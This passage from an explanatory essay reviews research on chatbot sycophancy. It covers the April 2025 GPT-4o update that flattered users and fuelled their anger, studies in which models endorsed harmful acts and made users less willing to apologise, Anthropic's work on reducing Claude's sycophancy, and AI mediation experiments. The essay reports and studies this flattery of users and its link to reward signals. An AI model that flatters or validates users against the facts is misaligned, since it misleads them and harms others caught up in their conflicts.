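Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, could see the problem by Sunday, and started to restore the previous version on Monday.

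Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. But its automated test results looked good, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

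The episode is weaker evidence about the cause than Facebook's tests with the angry reaction, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' ratings can't fully explain sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After training on example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. On ELEPHANT, a test of flattery in personal advice, their scores rose from 41–53% before the training on examples to 75–84% after it. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

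This suggests that developers teach much of the flattery themselves through the examples they choose. However, these models learned from fixed public datasets, not from a stream of ratings by ChatGPT's users. Later training could also increase the flattery. One of the three models, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 80% of the time after training on the example answers and 94% of the time in its final version.

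### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. It used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

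On the requests for advice, the paper reports that models endorsed users' actions 48% more than humans did, meaning 48 percentage points more. Human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, more than twice as often. A chart reproduced by the news site The Decoder shows that even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human figure. But these percentages count only answers that clearly endorsed or opposed the action, and a typical model gave just 885 such answers to the 3,027 requests.

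### Feeling right and making up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a version that treated their behaviour as justified, and the others to a version that disapproved of it. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a single reply.

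| Effect of the flattering reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7) | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (1–7) | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about it. Of those who had received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

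People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that judged the two versions by ratings and return visits would have kept the one that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show whether flattery made people stubborn or criticism made them sorry. The researchers acknowledge this important gap. They considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

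### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the same researchers, have since added a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used a second step to remove any validating language from the model's replies. In their main experiment, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or refusing to help somebody.

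By the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but for users of the flattering one the difference was only 0.13. The effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the study's main outcomes.

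A separate experiment in the same paper, with 1,099 people, comes closest to a failed replication of Cheng and colleagues' results. People did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the flattering chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. These outcomes differ from the rightness and repair that Cheng and colleagues measured, so the results don't contradict each other. But it is still unclear how much harm flattery does compared with a neutral answer rather than a critical one.

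Warning people about a chatbot's flattery doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some of them saw a permanent banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The warning lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations but did not measurably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. The experiment couldn't rule out a small benefit, a fall of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right they felt.

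*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that in most situations people found heavily flattering answers less warm than mildly supportive ones. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where the most extreme flattery seemed warmer again. If that result holds up, users are least likely to be put off by flattery when it may harm someone else.

### Training newer models to flatter less

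Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The most direct evidence on models from 2026 comes from Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users argued back (18% versus 9%), which they did most often about relationships.

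Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations in which a user pushes back or gives a long, one-sided account. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice.

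This is encouraging, but Claude also did the grading, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. The 9% also doesn't mean that Claude is far less sycophantic than the models Cheng and colleagues tested, because the researchers measured the share of clear verdicts that were endorsements, whereas Anthropic's classifier checked whole conversations for signs such as excessive praise or giving in under pressure.

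A common benchmark makes fairer comparisons possible. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), ELEPHANT looks for four kinds of flattery:

- validation, which affirms the user's feelings or behaviour
- indirectness, which softens criticism or guidance
- framing, which accepts the user's account of a situation without question
- moral sycophancy, which takes the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

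To test for the last of these, researchers take a story about a quarrel and rewrite it from the other person's point of view. If a model tells a man that he was right to miss a wedding and then tells his brother that he did nothing wrong either, it has sided with whoever was asking.

But ELEPHANT tests only half of what a good adviser does. A chatbot that bluntly told every user they were at fault would pass all four tests without helping anyone make peace. A fuller benchmark would also check whether the chatbot asks about the other person and suggests a way to talk to them. Better still, researchers could ask both brothers a month later how they were getting along.

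### Helping groups find common ground

AI can also work between people instead of taking one person's side. The best-known experiments are a few years old. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helped small groups of people in Britain, usually five at a time, discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

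1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The software used these predictions to hold a simulated election and pick the best drafts.
4. The members ranked the drafts they received and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The software revised the statement, and the members voted again.

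In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would outperform an experienced mediator.

The groups also became less divided. Agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of members on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't move closer together, so the mediation evidently mattered. But opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure deserves as much credit as the AI.

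Minorities supplied 29% of the opinions and had the same weight in the first statements. After the round of criticism, their weight rose to 36%, more than their share of the opinions. A mediator can rewrite a statement until it covers an objection, whereas a bridging feed ranks a post lower if one side dislikes it.

The experiments measured agreement but not whether people liked or trusted one another. Members of a group never spoke to each other, and Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation may deprive people of the chance to form relationships. They also cite earlier work in which a language model calmed partisan discussions by suggesting more even-tempered wording. That method improves a message before anyone reads it, which a feed can't do. But the suggestions might change only the message's tone without reducing the writer's contempt.

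Later work has mostly examined the limits of such mediation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay, warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write in standard English, which would give them less say in the simulated election. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group can also endorse a fair description of its disagreement.

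People may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The participants judged the idea without seeing any actual statements, so experience might change their minds.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses another limit, the time people still need to read and write, by exploring AI representatives that deliberate for them. That could save a lot of effort, but two representatives might reach an agreement while the people they represent still think as badly of each other as before.

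### Where the comparison breaks down

A chatbot company has less use for Facebook's defence that it only mirrors society, because a chatbot writes its own text, including any flattery, while a feed selects from what other people write. The company can also correct mistakes faster. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, whereas a social network that changes its ranking still has all the users who learned to write what the old ranking spread.

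Findings about crowds on social networks don't carry over well to chatbots. A chatbot's user isn't competing for attention, so a small group of loud users can't dominate the conversation, and nobody learns to write insults because insults spread further. The Financial Times' data editor argues that chatbots tend to steer users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgement, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). The figures for how much feeds amplify hostility therefore don't show how hostile a chatbot will make its users. Chatbots also have no equivalent of the chronological feed to serve as a baseline, so researchers have to choose between human advice, a neutral chatbot and no chatbot at all, and the choice affects the result.

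The lesson that short tests can mislead does apply to chatbots. OpenAI's brief trial of the new GPT-4o was as misleading as the first weeks of YouTube's test with tabloid-style videos.

Asking users what they want works moderately well for feeds but seems less promising for chatbots. A thumbs-up, unlike a click, is already a stated preference, and it still rewarded flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them. A company might get a more useful answer by asking a week later, after the user has acted on the advice.

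Bridging needs some adaptation for chatbots, since a private conversation has only one rater. The nearest equivalent to the opposing side is the other person in the quarrel. A developer could have volunteers read the same advice as if they were the man or his brother, and reward only answers that volunteers in both roles consider fair. This would guard against flattery more directly than the man's own rating does. It would be wrong in cases of abuse, because advice that protects the victim shouldn't need the abuser's approval.

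Letting users choose a chatbot's personality has the same problem as letting them choose their feed, because the choice also affects people who didn't make it. For example, if a man picks a chatbot that always agrees with him, his brother will still be waiting for an apology.
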